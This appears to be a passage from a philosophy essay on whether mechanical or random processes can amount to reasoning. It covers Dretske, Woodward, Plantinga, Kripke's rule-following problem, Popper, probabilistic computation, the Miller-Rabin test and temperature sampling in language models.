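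Fred Dretske, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. When a room cools and a thermostat switches on the furnace, the drop in temperature is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is the work of the electrician who connected the thermostat to the furnace, which is why a drop in temperature starts the furnace and not the doorbell. Dretske thought that meaning enters the causal explanation in the same way, with learning in place of the electrician. As a child, Anna had a brain state that occurred when roofs were wet. Learning connected this state to her expectation of rain because it was a sign of wet roofs, and wet roofs were often a sign of rain. This morning the state triggered her belief by its electrical properties alone, but it has that effect because of what it indicated when she was learning.

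This gives meaning a real role, but only during learning. What the state indicated years ago explains why Anna is wired as she is, and that wiring now produces her conclusion. If an accident assembled an exact physical copy of Anna this morning, the copy would draw the same conclusion, but on Dretske's account its states would mean nothing, because it has learned nothing. The account also works best for simple signs, because nobody has learned by repeated exposure to connect a sentence she has never met before with its consequences.

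*Program Explanation* (1990), by Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, gives meaning a role in explaining what happens in the present. Suppose water boils in a sealed flask, and one molecule strikes the glass at a weak point and cracks it. If that molecule had missed, another would have cracked the glass, because water at that temperature almost certainly contains some molecule fast enough. Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature "programs for" the cracking, because it ensures that some molecule will crack the glass, though it doesn't strike the glass itself. Someone who knows only about the single molecule has missed this part of the explanation. Similarly, the fact that Anna believes the roofs are wet might ensure that her brain is in one of the many states that would lead her to expect rain.

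A critic can reply that the molecule still did all the pushing. Jackson and Pettit accept this, since they claim only that meaning is relevant to the explanation. A more serious difficulty is that meaning might not be tied to brain states as temperature is tied to molecules. The temperature of water depends on how its molecules move, so naturally it ensures something about them. Reppert's banknote shows that meaning might be different, because being money ensures nothing about paper and ink. Jackson and Pettit's account therefore needs a theory that ties the meaning of a brain state closely enough to what the state does.

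In James Woodward's version of the interventionist test of causation, set out in *Making Things Happen* (2003), one thing causes another if someone could change the second by changing the first, without affecting the second by any other route. The first doesn't have to push the second. To find out whether fertiliser affects a crop, for example, a scientist varies the fertiliser and keeps everything else the same. The table above shows an experiment of this kind on the string machine. Researchers also try this on language models, by altering the written reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes.

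One can test whether meaning affects Anna's conclusion by varying the meaning and the physical form of a message separately. A neighbour might tell her that the fire crew washed the street, or leave a note saying so in German, which she reads well. The sound and the note have almost nothing physical in common, but either would make her give up her belief that it rained. If the neighbour had said that the crew watched the street, the sound would have been nearly the same, but she would have gone on believing that it rained. Her conclusion varies with the meaning of the message and hardly at all with its physical similarity to other messages.

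Such variations also help with the version of Ben's story in which he slipped because he was hurrying to bring in the washing. His belief did depend on the roofs, since he would not have hurried if they had been dry. But if he had seen smoke coming from the shed, he would also have hurried and slipped, and would still have woken up believing that it had rained. When a person infers something, her conclusion follows the content of her evidence across many such changes, and a single change is not enough to show this.

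Michael Baumgartner objected in 2009 that one cannot change what a brain state means while keeping everything physical the same, so the experiment never isolates the effect of meaning. Woodward answered that a fair test should hold fixed only what can stay fixed when the meaning changes. People accept that temperature affects a flask even though one cannot heat the water without speeding up its molecules. The philosopher Michael Rescorla, who has used Woodward's test to defend the causal relevance of content, goes further in 3:16's *Bayesian Models*, calling the view that computation is sensitive to syntax but not to semantics an "ungrounded philosophical dogma".

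Woodward's test is the best of these answers to the objection that meaning has no causal role, because it applies to the present and does not require causes to be pushes. However, it assumes that Anna's states have meanings and cannot explain what gives them those meanings. It also cannot settle whether the string machine's lines mean anything apart from its users, and Searle (2002) denies that any amount of syntax would be enough for meaning.

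### Soundness without a designer

An engineer chose the string machine's rule because it was sound. Popper had stressed that people design computers, so a mechanist needs to explain how a brain could acquire sound rules that nobody chose.

A machine could start with both rules described above. The forward rule writes the part after "then" when the part before it is found, and the backward rule writes the part before "then" when the part after it is found. Sensors check each new line against the world, and every false line makes the machine less likely to use the rule that produced it. Both rules produce true lines on rainy mornings, but when the fire crew has wet the roofs and there has been no rain, the backward rule falsely writes "it rained" and the machine becomes less likely to use it. The forward rule never produces a false line from true ones, so the machine eventually uses it almost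 exclusively. A more sophisticated machine would keep the backward rule for tentative guesses, since wet roofs usually do mean rain.

Someone built the sensors and the scheme of correction, but natural selection could shape inherited habits of thought in a similar way, and a child who acts on false conclusions is often corrected. In each case, a complete physical history would list the individual corrections, but it would not show that the forward rule was likely to prevail under almost any series of mornings. The rule was likely to prevail because it is sound, so a logical property of the rule helps explain a physical fact about the machine without exerting any force.

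A history of corrections can produce a thinker who follows a rule that never leads from truths to a falsehood anywhere. But this doesn't show that anyone could learn from experience that the rule *must* preserve truth. Reppert asked what experience could teach a person that contradictions are false in the furthest nebulae, and corrections on Earth cannot teach that. Knowing why the rule cannot fail takes further reasoning about the rule, like the reasoning about "if" above.

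The philosopher Alvin Plantinga doubts that natural selection would favour true beliefs in the first place. Lewis had raised the problem in passing, and Plantinga turned it into an argument about probability, in *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993), and later books. It runs roughly as follows:

1. If naturalism and evolution are both true, the probability that human thinking is reliable is low.
2. Anyone who accepts naturalism and evolution, and sees this, has a reason to stop trusting her own thinking.
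3. That reason applies to every belief she has, including her belief in naturalism and evolution.
4. So nobody who sees this can rationally believe both.

Plantinga accepts evolution, but thinks combining it with naturalism causes the trouble. He supports the first step by arguing that natural selection acts on what animals do. If the meaning of a belief has no effect on behaviour, selection cannot favour true beliefs over false ones. Even if it does have an effect, a false belief combined with an odd enough desire can lead to the right behaviour. Plantinga imagines a prehistoric man called Paul, who would love to be eaten by a tiger. Whenever Paul sees one, he thinks it is unlikely to eat him and runs away to look for a better prospect. He survives as well as a man who fears tigers. In *Where the Conflict Really Lies* (2011), Plantinga calculates that if each of a thousand independent beliefs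 has an even chance of being true, the probability that at least three quarters of them are true is less than 10⁻⁵⁸.

The calculation is correct, but beliefs are not independent. A person's beliefs about where things are come from one pair of eyes and one brain, so they tend to be right or wrong together. Paul's case has a similar weakness, because his mistake about this tiger saves him only if it happens to cancel out his desire. To find water, dodge a falling branch or persuade a friend to climb a tree, he would need a new mistake each time, and each would have to cancel out a desire in just the right way. A brain that kept track of where the tigers were would not depend on such coincidences. Branden Fitelson and Elliott Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, add that selection can act only on variants that actually arise. Plantinga would therefore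 have to show that ancestors with Paul's psychology existed, not merely that we can imagine them.

Other critics deny that Paul has the belief Plantinga attributes to him. If a state's meaning depends partly on its causes and effects, then a state that arises when tigers appear and makes Paul run, shout and warn his children is a belief that tigers are dangerous. This reply also answers the worry that meaning has no effect on behaviour, but only for someone who already accepts such a theory of meaning.

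Fitelson and Sober also attack the second step. People need not abandon a belief that is improbable given one piece of information if other evidence supports it, and they have plenty of evidence that their thinking is often reliable. Plantinga answers that this evidence comes from the very thinking in question. He compares the naturalist to someone who learns that she has swallowed a drug that ruins the reasoning of nearly everyone who takes it. She can't reassure herself by checking her reasoning, because the drug may have affected the check. The comparison is fair only if the first step is true, and the case for that step is weak for everyday beliefs about tigers and branches. It is stronger for beliefs about metaphysics, since being right about naturalism didn't help our ancestors survive. On metaphysical questions, people depend on methods they have tested elsewhere, such as the forward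 rule.

### Which rule a machine follows

The string machine can get from truths to truths by following a sound rule, but only if there is a fact about which rule it follows. Haugeland shows how much doubt is possible by imagining a machine that prints lines such as "= 5 = 1 ÷" and "8 4 − 1 × 5 =", which are gibberish if the symbols have their usual meanings. Meanings can be reassigned among its fifteen symbols in over a trillion ways, but most of them only produce different gibberish. In one of these codes, "=" means one, "5" means plus, "1" means equals and "÷" means two, so the first line reads 1 + 1 = 2. The second reads 8 − 4 = 3 + 1, and the other lines are also true. Haugeland concludes that this code is not arbitrary. Someone who has it can predict how the machine will finish a line, and can learn about numbers from what it prints.

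Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), described a doubt that remains even when a reading makes every line true. His example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) also uses, concerns a person who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus":

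*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

If she meant quus, the answer that agrees with her past use is 5. Every sum she has done fits both functions. For example, 40 plus 12 and 40 quus 12 are both 52. She may say that she learned a general rule, such as counting out two heaps of marbles together. The sceptic then asks what she meant by "counting", since that word also has a deviant reading that fits all her past use. Most people have added larger numbers, but the sceptic can always choose a number larger than any a given person has dealt with.

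Kripke's sceptic grants a speaker perfect memory and complete access to her own mind, but still claims that nothing about her makes it the case that she meant addition by "plus". Kripke thought the conclusion that nobody ever means anything was "insane and intolerable". He took from Wittgenstein the proposal that a person counts as meaning addition if she uses the word as her community does, although no fact about her alone settles what she means.

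Machines face the same problem. Like the machine that gave 13 for 7 and 5, a calculator that gives 5 for 68 + 57 may be adding incorrectly, or it may be correctly performing a different operation, "quadding".

Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, used Kripke's example to argue that thinking is not a physical process. As Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, sets it out, the argument has two premises:

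1. All formal thinking, such as adding or inferring "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q", is determinate.
2. No physical process is determinate.
3. So no formal thinking is a physical process.

A process is determinate, in this sense, if it is a case of one function and of no incompatible one. Ross supports the first premise by appealing to validity. A valid form has no counterexamples, even among cases nobody will ever reach, so a person has not reasoned validly if what she did was equally a case of another form that sometimes fails. For the second premise he relies on functions like quus, but puts the point where they differ from addition out of reach. One agrees with addition up to 10⁴⁰ years and is one too high after that, so no machine could last long enough to reveal which of the two it was computing. Kripke's sceptic concludes that there is no fact about which function a machine computes,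 but Ross concludes that it computes neither and imitates addition "the way puppets walk".

The argument raises a direct problem for the string machine. Everything the machine will ever do also fits an unsound rule: "write the part after 'then', unless it is longer than a billion billion symbols, in which case write 'P'". If nothing makes the machine follow the sound rule rather than this one, then following a sound rule isn't how the machine preserves truth.

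One reply appeals to dispositions, or what a thing would do in circumstances that may never arise. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Likewise, a person who has never encountered the number 57 may be disposed to answer 125 if asked for 68 + 57. This rules out the original quus, but Kripke notes that dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so large that she would die before hearing them in full, and the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those numbers. She is also disposed to make mistakes. If she regularly forgets to carry, the dispositional reply implies that she means a function for which her wrong answers are right.

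The mechanist does better to look at how the machine produces its answer. An ordinary adding machine works column by column. To add 68 and 57, it adds 8 and 7, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 6, 5 and the carried 1 to get 12, which gives 125. Each column has only 200 possible cases (ten digits by ten digits, with or without a carried 1), and an engineer can check them all. The machine handles longer numbers by repeating the same operation. A machine that computed quus would need an extra part to compare the inputs with 57, and one can open the adding machine and see that it has no such part.

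This excludes every variant of quus that would need different machinery, including the redefined ones. Kripke's sceptic can still ask why the machine's true function is the one it would compute with endless time and no wear, when a real machine would jam. If a worn gear slips whenever a sum has more than ninety columns, a purely physical description includes both the slipping and the carrying. To call the slipping a fault but not the carrying, one needs an idea of what the machine is for.

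A calculator's designer determines what it is supposed to compute. Peter Dillard, a critic of Ross, points out that engineers easily distinguish "and" gates from "or" gates in a circuit. Feser answers that the distinction depends on what the designer had in mind, so it relies on a person whose thoughts are already determinate. For a brain, the mechanist appeals to selection and learning. A heart that stops has failed, even though nobody designed it, because hearts were selected for pumping blood. Ruth Millikan applied this idea to Kripke's problem in a 1990 paper about hoverflies. A male hoverfly intercepts a passing female by turning through an angle that depends on how her image crosses his eye. Some angles may never have come up in the history of the species. A bizarre rule that differs from the real one only at those angles would also fit every successful ancestor's behaviour. But the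 exception in the bizarre rule played no part in any ancestor's success, so in Millikan's view selection did not favour it.

A selected function can leave it unclear what a brain state represents. Feser borrows an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, of a dog whose brain has evolved a state that helps it get meat. A vegetable protein with the same look, smell and taste would satisfy and nourish the dog equally well, so it is unclear whether the state represents meat or anything with those qualities, and whether a dog that eats the substitute has made a mistake. People can draw such distinctions because they ask what things are made of and correct each other's answers, and a theory of selected function needs to include that kind of learning. Feser also argues that wider physical facts don't help, because even if we treat the brain and its whole environment as a single large machine,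 nothing in it shows whether the next answer is a sum or a malfunction. But this large machine contains the history of selection and correction, which is what biologists use to decide whether a heart has malfunctioned. As an Aristotelian, Feser accepts that living things have natural purposes, so he cannot object to natural malfunction and has to claim instead that natural purposes are never precise enough for logic.

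He does claim this, arguing that material things only approximate pure forms, as no door is a perfect rectangle. Haugeland's comparison of two ways to bet at poker suggests otherwise. A player who bets with spoonfuls of coloured sand can never bet exactly 613 units, but a player with chips can do so every time, using six blue chips worth 100 each, one red chip worth 10 and three white chips worth 1 each. Digital machines handle symbols the way players handle chips, so their sums are exact. However, Ross's own argument does not depend on approximation, and a player with chips may still be following a rule that only looks like the rule for counting them.

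The remaining reply is that the same doubt applies to human thinkers. Kripke raised it about people, and he rejected mental images, inner experiences and the grasp of an abstract meaning as answers to it. If the doubt shows that a calculator doesn't add, it seems to show that Ross doesn't either. Ross finds this incredible. Someone who says that people only simulate addition must know what real addition is, and Ross thinks that knowing this already means having a determinate thought. Feser adds that if nobody ever reasons validly, nobody has a valid argument for that conclusion.

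These are good reasons to believe that people add, but a mechanist can believe it too. He can then argue that the sceptic's standard for adding is too high, because people do add and no fact that Kripke examined would meet that standard. Wein (2013) takes a similar view in *Purity of Form and Function*, a reply to Ross. He sees no good reason to think that logical thinking requires "pure forms". On this view, validity belongs to the form of an argument, which covers infinitely many cases. A thinker needs only a procedure that agrees with the form and whose departures from it count as errors.

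To distinguish people from calculators, Feser has to say what an immaterial thought has that a brain state lacks. He answers that a word or a nerve signal is distinct from its meaning, so one can always ask how it came to have that meaning. A concept, in his view, has no nature apart from what it means, so the sceptic cannot ask the same question about it. Kripke had considered the idea that meaning addition is a basic mental state, and dismissed it as desperate and mysterious. Feser replies that a mysterious view is better than an incoherent one. But saying that a concept by its nature determines the answer to every possible sum only restates what needed explaining, and calling the concept immaterial does not explain how it does so. The column-by-column machine, together with a history that separates its faults from its normal working, at least explains why the answer to 68 + 57 is 125,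 and why 5 would be a mistake.

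## What randomness can add to reasoning

The string machine is deterministic, but a brain may not be. Quantum mechanics appears to allow events that nothing fixes in advance, and some of these may affect what a person thinks. A defender of the dilemma argument answers that a chance event is no more a reason than a fixed cause is. If a random event in Anna's brain, like a coin toss, made her believe that it had rained, that event would not support her belief.

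The philosopher R. E. Hobart illustrated this claim in 1934. For a man to make an uncaused decision, he wrote, would be "just as if his legs should suddenly spring up" and carry him somewhere he didn't want to go. Hobart concluded that freedom needs determinism. *Popper and Free Will* (Frederick, 2010) pairs the image with an objection from Bertrand Russell, who pointed out that people can influence one another only because they know roughly which causes lead to which actions. Persuasion also depends on causation, since nobody could talk Anna out of her belief by mentioning the fire crew if what she heard had no effect on what she thought.

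Hobart's image suits a belief that comes from nowhere, but the probabilities in a random process can depend on evidence. Suppose Anna's brain works partly at random, so that seeing the wet roofs gives her a 95% chance of concluding that it rained. If she had also seen the fire crew, the chance would have been 2%. The blow to Ben's head gives him a 95% chance of forming the same belief, whatever he has seen. Both processes are random, but only Anna's belief depends on evidence. The randomness is not one of her reasons and only makes her a slightly unreliable reasoner.

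If Anna could have looked at the roofs and drawn no conclusion, then it was partly luck that she drew one. But that luck doesn't replace her reasons. A mathematician has still proved her theorem even if she was lucky that the telephone didn't ring at the crucial moment.

### Clouds, clocks and plastic control

In his 1965 lecture *Of Clouds and Clocks*, Popper imagined a line running from clouds, the most disorderly things, to clocks, the most orderly. He put a swarm of gnats near the cloud end, since each gnat flies at random but turns back when it strays too far from the rest, and the solar system near the clock end. *Clouds, Clocks, and the Study of Politics* (Almond and Genco, 1977) describes how Newton's success persuaded most thinkers that every cloud was really a clock whose workings nobody yet understood. After quantum theory emerged in the 1920s, the prevailing view became that even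 the best clock is slightly disorderly. Popper thought that neither view left room for human reason.

The lecture honoured the physicist Arthur Compton and took up a puzzle of his. According to *Freedom And Plastic Control* (1972), Compton had once remarked on how confident an audience in New Haven had been that he would arrive to lecture on the agreed date, though his work had taken him to the Rocky Mountains and Italy in the meantime. As a purely physical event, his leaving Italy for New Haven at the right moment was extremely improbable. The audience was relying on an agreement, and Popper wanted to know how something so abstract could move a body across an ocean.

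Compton had designed a model of a free decision, though he did not much like it. In it, an amplifier magnifies a single quantum jump, which either sets off an explosion or destroys the relay that would have set it off. In an extract from the lecture on the Information Philosopher website, Popper objected that the apparatus is unnecessary, because a person could just as well toss a penny to decide whether to pull a trigger. He allowed that some snap decisions might work like this, such as those of a pilot in an emergency, but he thought they revealed little about rational behaviour. Frederick notes that Popper later admitted this objection was too quick. The random events might only supply the options, and the decision would be the selection among them, which need not be random.

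David Hume wrote that there is no medium between chance and absolute necessity. Popper called this view absurd and looked for "something intermediate in character between perfect chance and perfect determinism". His candidate was "plastic control", which he contrasted with the "cast-iron" control of a clock. Plastic control works by trial and the elimination of error. A composer who needs an ending for a melody tries out phrases as they occur to her, perhaps in no particular order. She checks each against the rules of harmony and what she wants from the piece, and discards those that fail. The phrase that survives usually creates a new problem, such as how to lead into it, and she starts again. The control is plastic because she can also criticise her standards. If every phrase she likes breaks the same rule, she may drop the rule. Popper thought evolution worked in a similar way, with organisms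 as the trials.

Frederick objects that this does not escape the choice between determinism and chance. If the composer's standards determine what she keeps, then in Popper's own view she is not free. If they only guide her, she might have kept a different phrase in exactly the same circumstances, and it seems to be chance that she didn't. Her decision to obey the standards at all raises the same difficulty. Frederick tries to help Popper by using Popper's own theory of propensities, on which probabilities measure real tendencies in a situation. Thinking about a reason then makes some decisions more likely and others less so. This is enough to answer Russell, because other people can roughly predict what the composer will do, but it doesn't answer Hobart. Frederick believes that undetermined actions need not be random, but to show this he has to add an account of action from the philosopher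 Jennifer Hornsby.

Frederick's objection is serious for Popper's theory of freedom. It matters less for reasoning, because a machine can carry out the composer's whole procedure. One program can generate phrases at random, another can reject those that break the rules, and a third can revise a rule that rejects too much. Popper was right that Hume had overlooked something between pure chance and strict necessity, but this procedure consists entirely of random and deterministic steps, so a defender of the dilemma argument can't use it as an example of a process that is neither.

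Popper thought freedom required more than this procedure. If probabilistic laws governed a person's choices, they would fix how often she made each choice over a long enough series of similar occasions, and he thought this restricted her freedom too much. He therefore held that theories and aims could interfere even with probabilistic laws. Reasoning does not seem to require such interference, whether or not freedom does. Someone who works out 68 + 57 column by column is still adding, even if she forgets to carry in one attempt out of 100 and gets the wrong answer.

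### Speech that suits the situation

An older argument for something between chance and necessity is based on how people converse. In 1637 René Descartes wrote that one could easily conceive of a machine that cries out when somebody touches it. But he denied that any machine could arrange words to answer the meaning of whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. The linguist Noam Chomsky revived the argument in *Cartesian Linguistics* (1966). He described ordinary speech as unlimited in variety and not controlled by stimuli, yet appropriate to the situation. In an earlier essay he had given the example of someone looking at a painting. She might say that it is Dutch, that it clashes with the wallpaper, or that it reminds her of last summer's camping trip, and nothing in the painting determines which remark she makes.

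Vincent Carchidi uses these observations to argue that language models do not have minds in "Rescuing Mind from the Machines", an essay for *Philosophy Now*. A forum post by Wayfarer (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ground of Reason*, summarises the argument. Carchidi accepts that the models produce new strings of words that are in some sense appropriate, but he thinks their training data and algorithms determine what they produce, so their words are triggered rather than chosen. He says that a person's surroundings "appear to elicit utterances, but not cause them", and concludes that human speech is neither determined nor random.

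Descartes's prediction has failed, since language models now give fitting replies to almost anything people say to them. Carchidi can accept this, because he relies on a claim about the causes of human speech. But the observations about speech don't support that claim, because they show only that the painting alone does not determine what the viewer says. A deterministic process depends on its present state as well as its input, and the viewer's state includes her memories, her mood and what she wants from the conversation. Even Turing's wheel responds differently to the same lever position depending on the wheel's current position.

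The appropriateness of speech is evidence that it has causes. Suppose the viewer mentions the camping trip because the painting shows a lake like the one where she camped. If it had shown a sea battle, she would probably have said something else. If her remarks did not depend on what was in front of her, it would be an extraordinary coincidence that they kept fitting it. Chomsky says a situation can incline a person to say something without compelling her, but a probabilistic cause does that too. If the lake makes a remark about camping more likely without making it certain, the viewer's speech comes from a random process whose probabilities depend on her situation.

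Carchidi also objects that language models have no thoughts to express. This is a separate objection about meaning, and it would be just as strong if the models contained a process that was neither deterministic nor random.

### Turing's roulette wheel

Turing proposed several uses for a random element in a computer, including searching for solutions, but he didn't propose it as a way to make the machine free. In his example, a machine looks for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A systematic machine tries 51, then 52, and so on, while a random one picks numbers until it finds one that works. The systematic machine does better here because it reaches the only solution, 81, on its thirty-first attempt, whereas a machine that picks at random and doesn't remember its earlier picks would need 149 attempts on average. But the systematic method wastes time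 when it has to go through a long stretch without solutions first. Turing thought that learning was a search with a great many acceptable solutions, and that random trials would suit it better.

Another use of randomness was in experiments in training machines. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot quotes a proposal from about 1951 to give each machine a tape of random 0s and 1s to use whenever it had to make a choice. An experimenter could then fake the entries at, say, ten places to steer one machine's development. About one in 1,024 of the machines with unaltered tapes would get the same ten entries by chance, and would develop at least as well.

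As a young man, Turing was inclined to give indeterminism a larger role. In an unpublished essay, "Nature of Spirit", he wrote that a person's will determines what atoms do in a small part of the brain, or possibly all over it, and that the rest of the body amplifies the effect. Proudfoot finds a similar view in a popular book by the astronomer Arthur Eddington, which Turing had borrowed from his school library. The view does not clearly appear in Turing's later work. In 1950 he wrote that people sometimes describe a computer with a random element as having free will, but that he would not use the phrase himself.

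Turing returned to the subject in a 1951 radio talk, "Can Digital Computers Think?". A brain seems to involve free will, but a program completely determines what a digital computer does. Turing saw two ways to reconcile these facts. The feeling of free will might be an illusion, or people might have free will although nobody could tell this from their behaviour. In the second case, a machine that imitated them perfectly would be "a mere sham". He did not know how to decide between the two. In either case, a machine that imitated a brain would have to appear to have free will, and he suggested making its behaviour depend on a roulette wheel or a supply of radium. He added that even this was not necessary, because a deterministic machine can look just as random to an observer.

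Proudfoot explains that a roulette wheel would not make a machine free in any ordinary sense, because the machine could have acted differently only if the wheel had stopped somewhere else. She thinks Turing regarded free will as what he called an "emotional" concept, one whose correct use depends partly on how observers respond, as the use of "red" arguably does. On this reading, even a deterministic machine could count as the origin of its actions if it surprised its teacher as a good pupil does. The philosopher Jack Copeland instead reads Turing as saying that such a machine would merely imitate a being with free will. Proudfoot's reading fits Turing's remark that he would be inclined to credit a surprising machine with having "originated something". But Turing uses "emotional" in passages about intelligence, so Proudfoot is inferring that he also applied the idea to free will.

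Neither reading would settle whether a machine reasons. Being free may depend partly on how others respond, but whether Anna inferred that it had rained does not. Even if her neighbours found Ben's announcement about the rain far more surprising than hers, he would still have inferred nothing.

### What fair coins cannot compute

In *Computability by Probabilistic Machines* (1956), Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved that a machine with a random element can solve only the problems that an ordinary Turing machine can solve, provided that the random element is a fair coin and the problem has a definite answer.

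The proof is easiest to follow for a yes-or-no question and a machine that is right with probability greater than one half. Suppose the machine flips its coin twice, and answers "no" if both flips land tails and "yes" otherwise. An ordinary machine can run the same program four times, once for each possible pair of flips. It gets "yes" three times and "no" once, so it answers "yes". If the program sets no limit on the number of flips, the ordinary machine tries every sequence of one flip, then every sequence of two, and so on, tracking the share that leads to each answer. Only the right answer's share can pass one half, and it eventually must, so the machine waits until one answer's share does and then gives that answer.

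This method can be too slow to be practical. For a program that flips a coin 20 times, the ordinary machine may need more than a million runs, and for 100 flips, more than 10³⁰. The theorem is about what machines can compute at all, and leaves open whether coin flips make them faster.

De Leeuw and his colleagues showed that a biased coin could let a machine compute something no deterministic machine can, if the coin's probability of landing heads were an uncomputable number. By counting heads over enough tosses, the machine could work out any number of that probability's digits with an arbitrarily small risk of error. But the new information would come from the coin's exact bias, which the random tosses would only help the machine measure.

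The theorem also does not cover tasks without a definite answer. A machine that prints its coin flips forever will almost certainly produce a sequence that no ordinary Turing machine could print, but nobody could have specified that sequence beforehand as the one they wanted. The theorem does not address Penrose's suggestion that the brain uses physical laws that are uncomputable but not random, either.

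### Testing whether a number is prime

The Miller-Rabin test shows how chance can speed up a reliable method. It tests whether a large odd number *n* is prime without searching for factors. MathWorld's *Miller's Primality Test* states the rule for a base *a*, which is a number from 2 to *n* − 2. In steps, it is:

1. Halve *n* − 1 until an odd number *d* remains. For 221, halving 220 twice gives 55.
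2. Raise *a* to the power *d*, divide by *n* and keep the remainder. If the remainder is 1 or *n* − 1, *n* passes.
3. Otherwise, square the remainder and reduce it in the same way, up to one time fewer than the number of halvings. If *n* − 1 appears, *n* passes.
4. If it never appears, *n* is composite, meaning that it has smaller factors.

A prime always passes the test. If *n* is prime, then *a* raised to the power *n* − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*, and the only remainders whose squares leave 1 are 1 and *n* − 1. The repeated squarings lead up to that power, so they must either start at 1 or reach 1 from *n* − 1.

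Here are two bases for 221:

| Base | Remainder after raising to the power 55 | Remainder after squaring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 174 | 47 | 220 | passes |
| 137 | 188 | 205 | composite |

In the Miller–Rabin test, base 174 wrongly suggests that 221 is prime, when it is 13 × 17. Base 137 proves that 221 is composite, although the calculation doesn't reveal the factors. Of the 218 possible bases, only 21, 47, 174 and 200 are misleading.

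Michael Rabin, who randomized the test in 1980, proved that a composite number passes it for at most a quarter of the possible bases. If a machine chooses twenty bases independently at random, a composite number therefore has at most a 4⁻²⁰ chance of passing every round, which is less than one in a trillion.

The reason to think that 221 is composite lies in the arithmetic the machine does with 137, not in the random draw that produced 137. The machine's verdict also depends on the number it is testing. If it had received 223, which is prime, no base would have led it to answer "composite". A method can therefore use random steps and still reach conclusions that depend on their grounds. Choosing bases at random helps because no finite list of bases exposes every composite number, and because someone who knew which bases a machine would use might be able to construct a composite number that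 passed them all.

This has an everyday application in RSA, a widely used encryption system whose keys are made from large primes. Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026) explains that one can find such primes by sampling numbers and rejecting those that aren't prime, with the prime number theorem giving the expected number of attempts. Among numbers of about 300 digits, roughly one in 690 is prime. Randomness also serves secrecy, because an attacker who could predict the primes could break the encryption.

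Mathematicians have since shown that testing for primes does not need chance. In 2002, Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published a deterministic test whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the number of digits. Gary Miller's original test of 1976 was also deterministic, but it relied on an unproved assumption. According to MathWorld, he showed that every composite *n* has an exposing base below 70(ln *n*)² if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that Levent Alpöge announced a machine-checked proof of that hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude, on 20 November 2026. Miller's test therefore no longer rests on an assumption. It would expose 221 at once, because base 2 exposes every odd composite number below 2,047. But for a 300-digit number, Miller's bound could require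 testing about 33 million bases, and even a later improvement by Eric Bach could require nearly a million. Testing twenty random bases is far quicker, and the remaining risk of error is negligible.

Random choices can save memory as well as time. Suppose a robot has to find out whether two rooms in a maze are connected, and can remember little more than where it is. With a simple fixed rule, such as always taking the leftmost door, it might circle through the same few rooms forever. If it chooses doors at random, it will almost certainly reach every connected room eventually. In 2005 Omer Reingold published a deterministic method for this problem that needs hardly more memory.

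In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that L = BPL. L is the class of yes-or-no problems that a deterministic machine can solve with memory that grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. BPL is the corresponding class for machines that may flip coins, within a reasonable number of steps and with a small chance of error. The equality means that on these problems, too, coins save no more than a constant factor in memory. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, calls it one of the great conjectures about removing chance from computation, short of P = BPP, the corresponding statement about running time. He adds that nobody had seriously doubted it.

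These results count against the view that chance itself is the source of reasoning. A deterministic machine can reach the same answers on many problems where random steps help, though sometimes more slowly.

### How language models choose words

A language model also combines fixed calculation with chance. It uses the text so far to calculate a score for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Software turns the scores into probabilities, draws a token at random according to them, and adds it to the text. These steps then repeat with the longer text.

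The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If token *i* has the score *zᵢ* and the temperature is *T*, the probability of drawing it is:

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

The sum runs over all the possible tokens. Suppose a prompt says that the roofs, the street and the garden are all wet, "so last night it probably", and that only three words could follow. If their scores are 3, 1 and 0, the probabilities are:

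| Temperature | "rained" (score 3) | "snowed" (score 1) | "hailed" (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.9% | 23.1% | 14.0% |
| 1 | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| 0.5 | 98.0% | 1.8% | 0.2% |

At a temperature of zero, the software picks the word with the highest score. The process is then deterministic, apart from small differences in how some hardware rounds numbers. Even at higher temperatures, the draw usually comes from a pseudo-random generator, so someone who knew the generator's starting number could reproduce the whole answer.

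A user can therefore switch a model between the deterministic and random processes in the dilemma argument by changing the temperature, which doesn't change how the model calculates scores from a given text. Temperature therefore doesn't affect whether that calculation takes proper account of the evidence in the prompt. To test whether it does, we have to change the evidence, for instance by adding the fire crew to the prompt, and see whether the scores change as they should.

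The setting can still affect the outcome of a longer piece of reasoning, because each word drawn becomes part of the text the model uses to calculate the next scores. A model that happens to draw "snowed" may go on to explain why the snow has melted.

A low temperature makes a model more consistent, which people can easily mistake for being more logical. If "rained" has the highest score, the model at temperature zero will write "rained" every time, even when the fire crew was responsible. Similarly, varied answers at a high temperature don't show creativity or free choice, since a loaded die also gives varied results.

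Chance can help a model reach correct conclusions. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), used random sampling to have models write out their reasoning for the same problem many times, then took the most common final answer. On a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the score of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method resembles repeated rounds of the Miller-Rabin test, but it has no comparable guarantee. Rabin proved that, for any composite number, at most a quarter of the bases can mislead the test. If a model misreads a problem in the same way nearly every time, the most common answer will be wrong, and more samples will only make that answer look more reliable.

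## Whether following rules amounts to understanding

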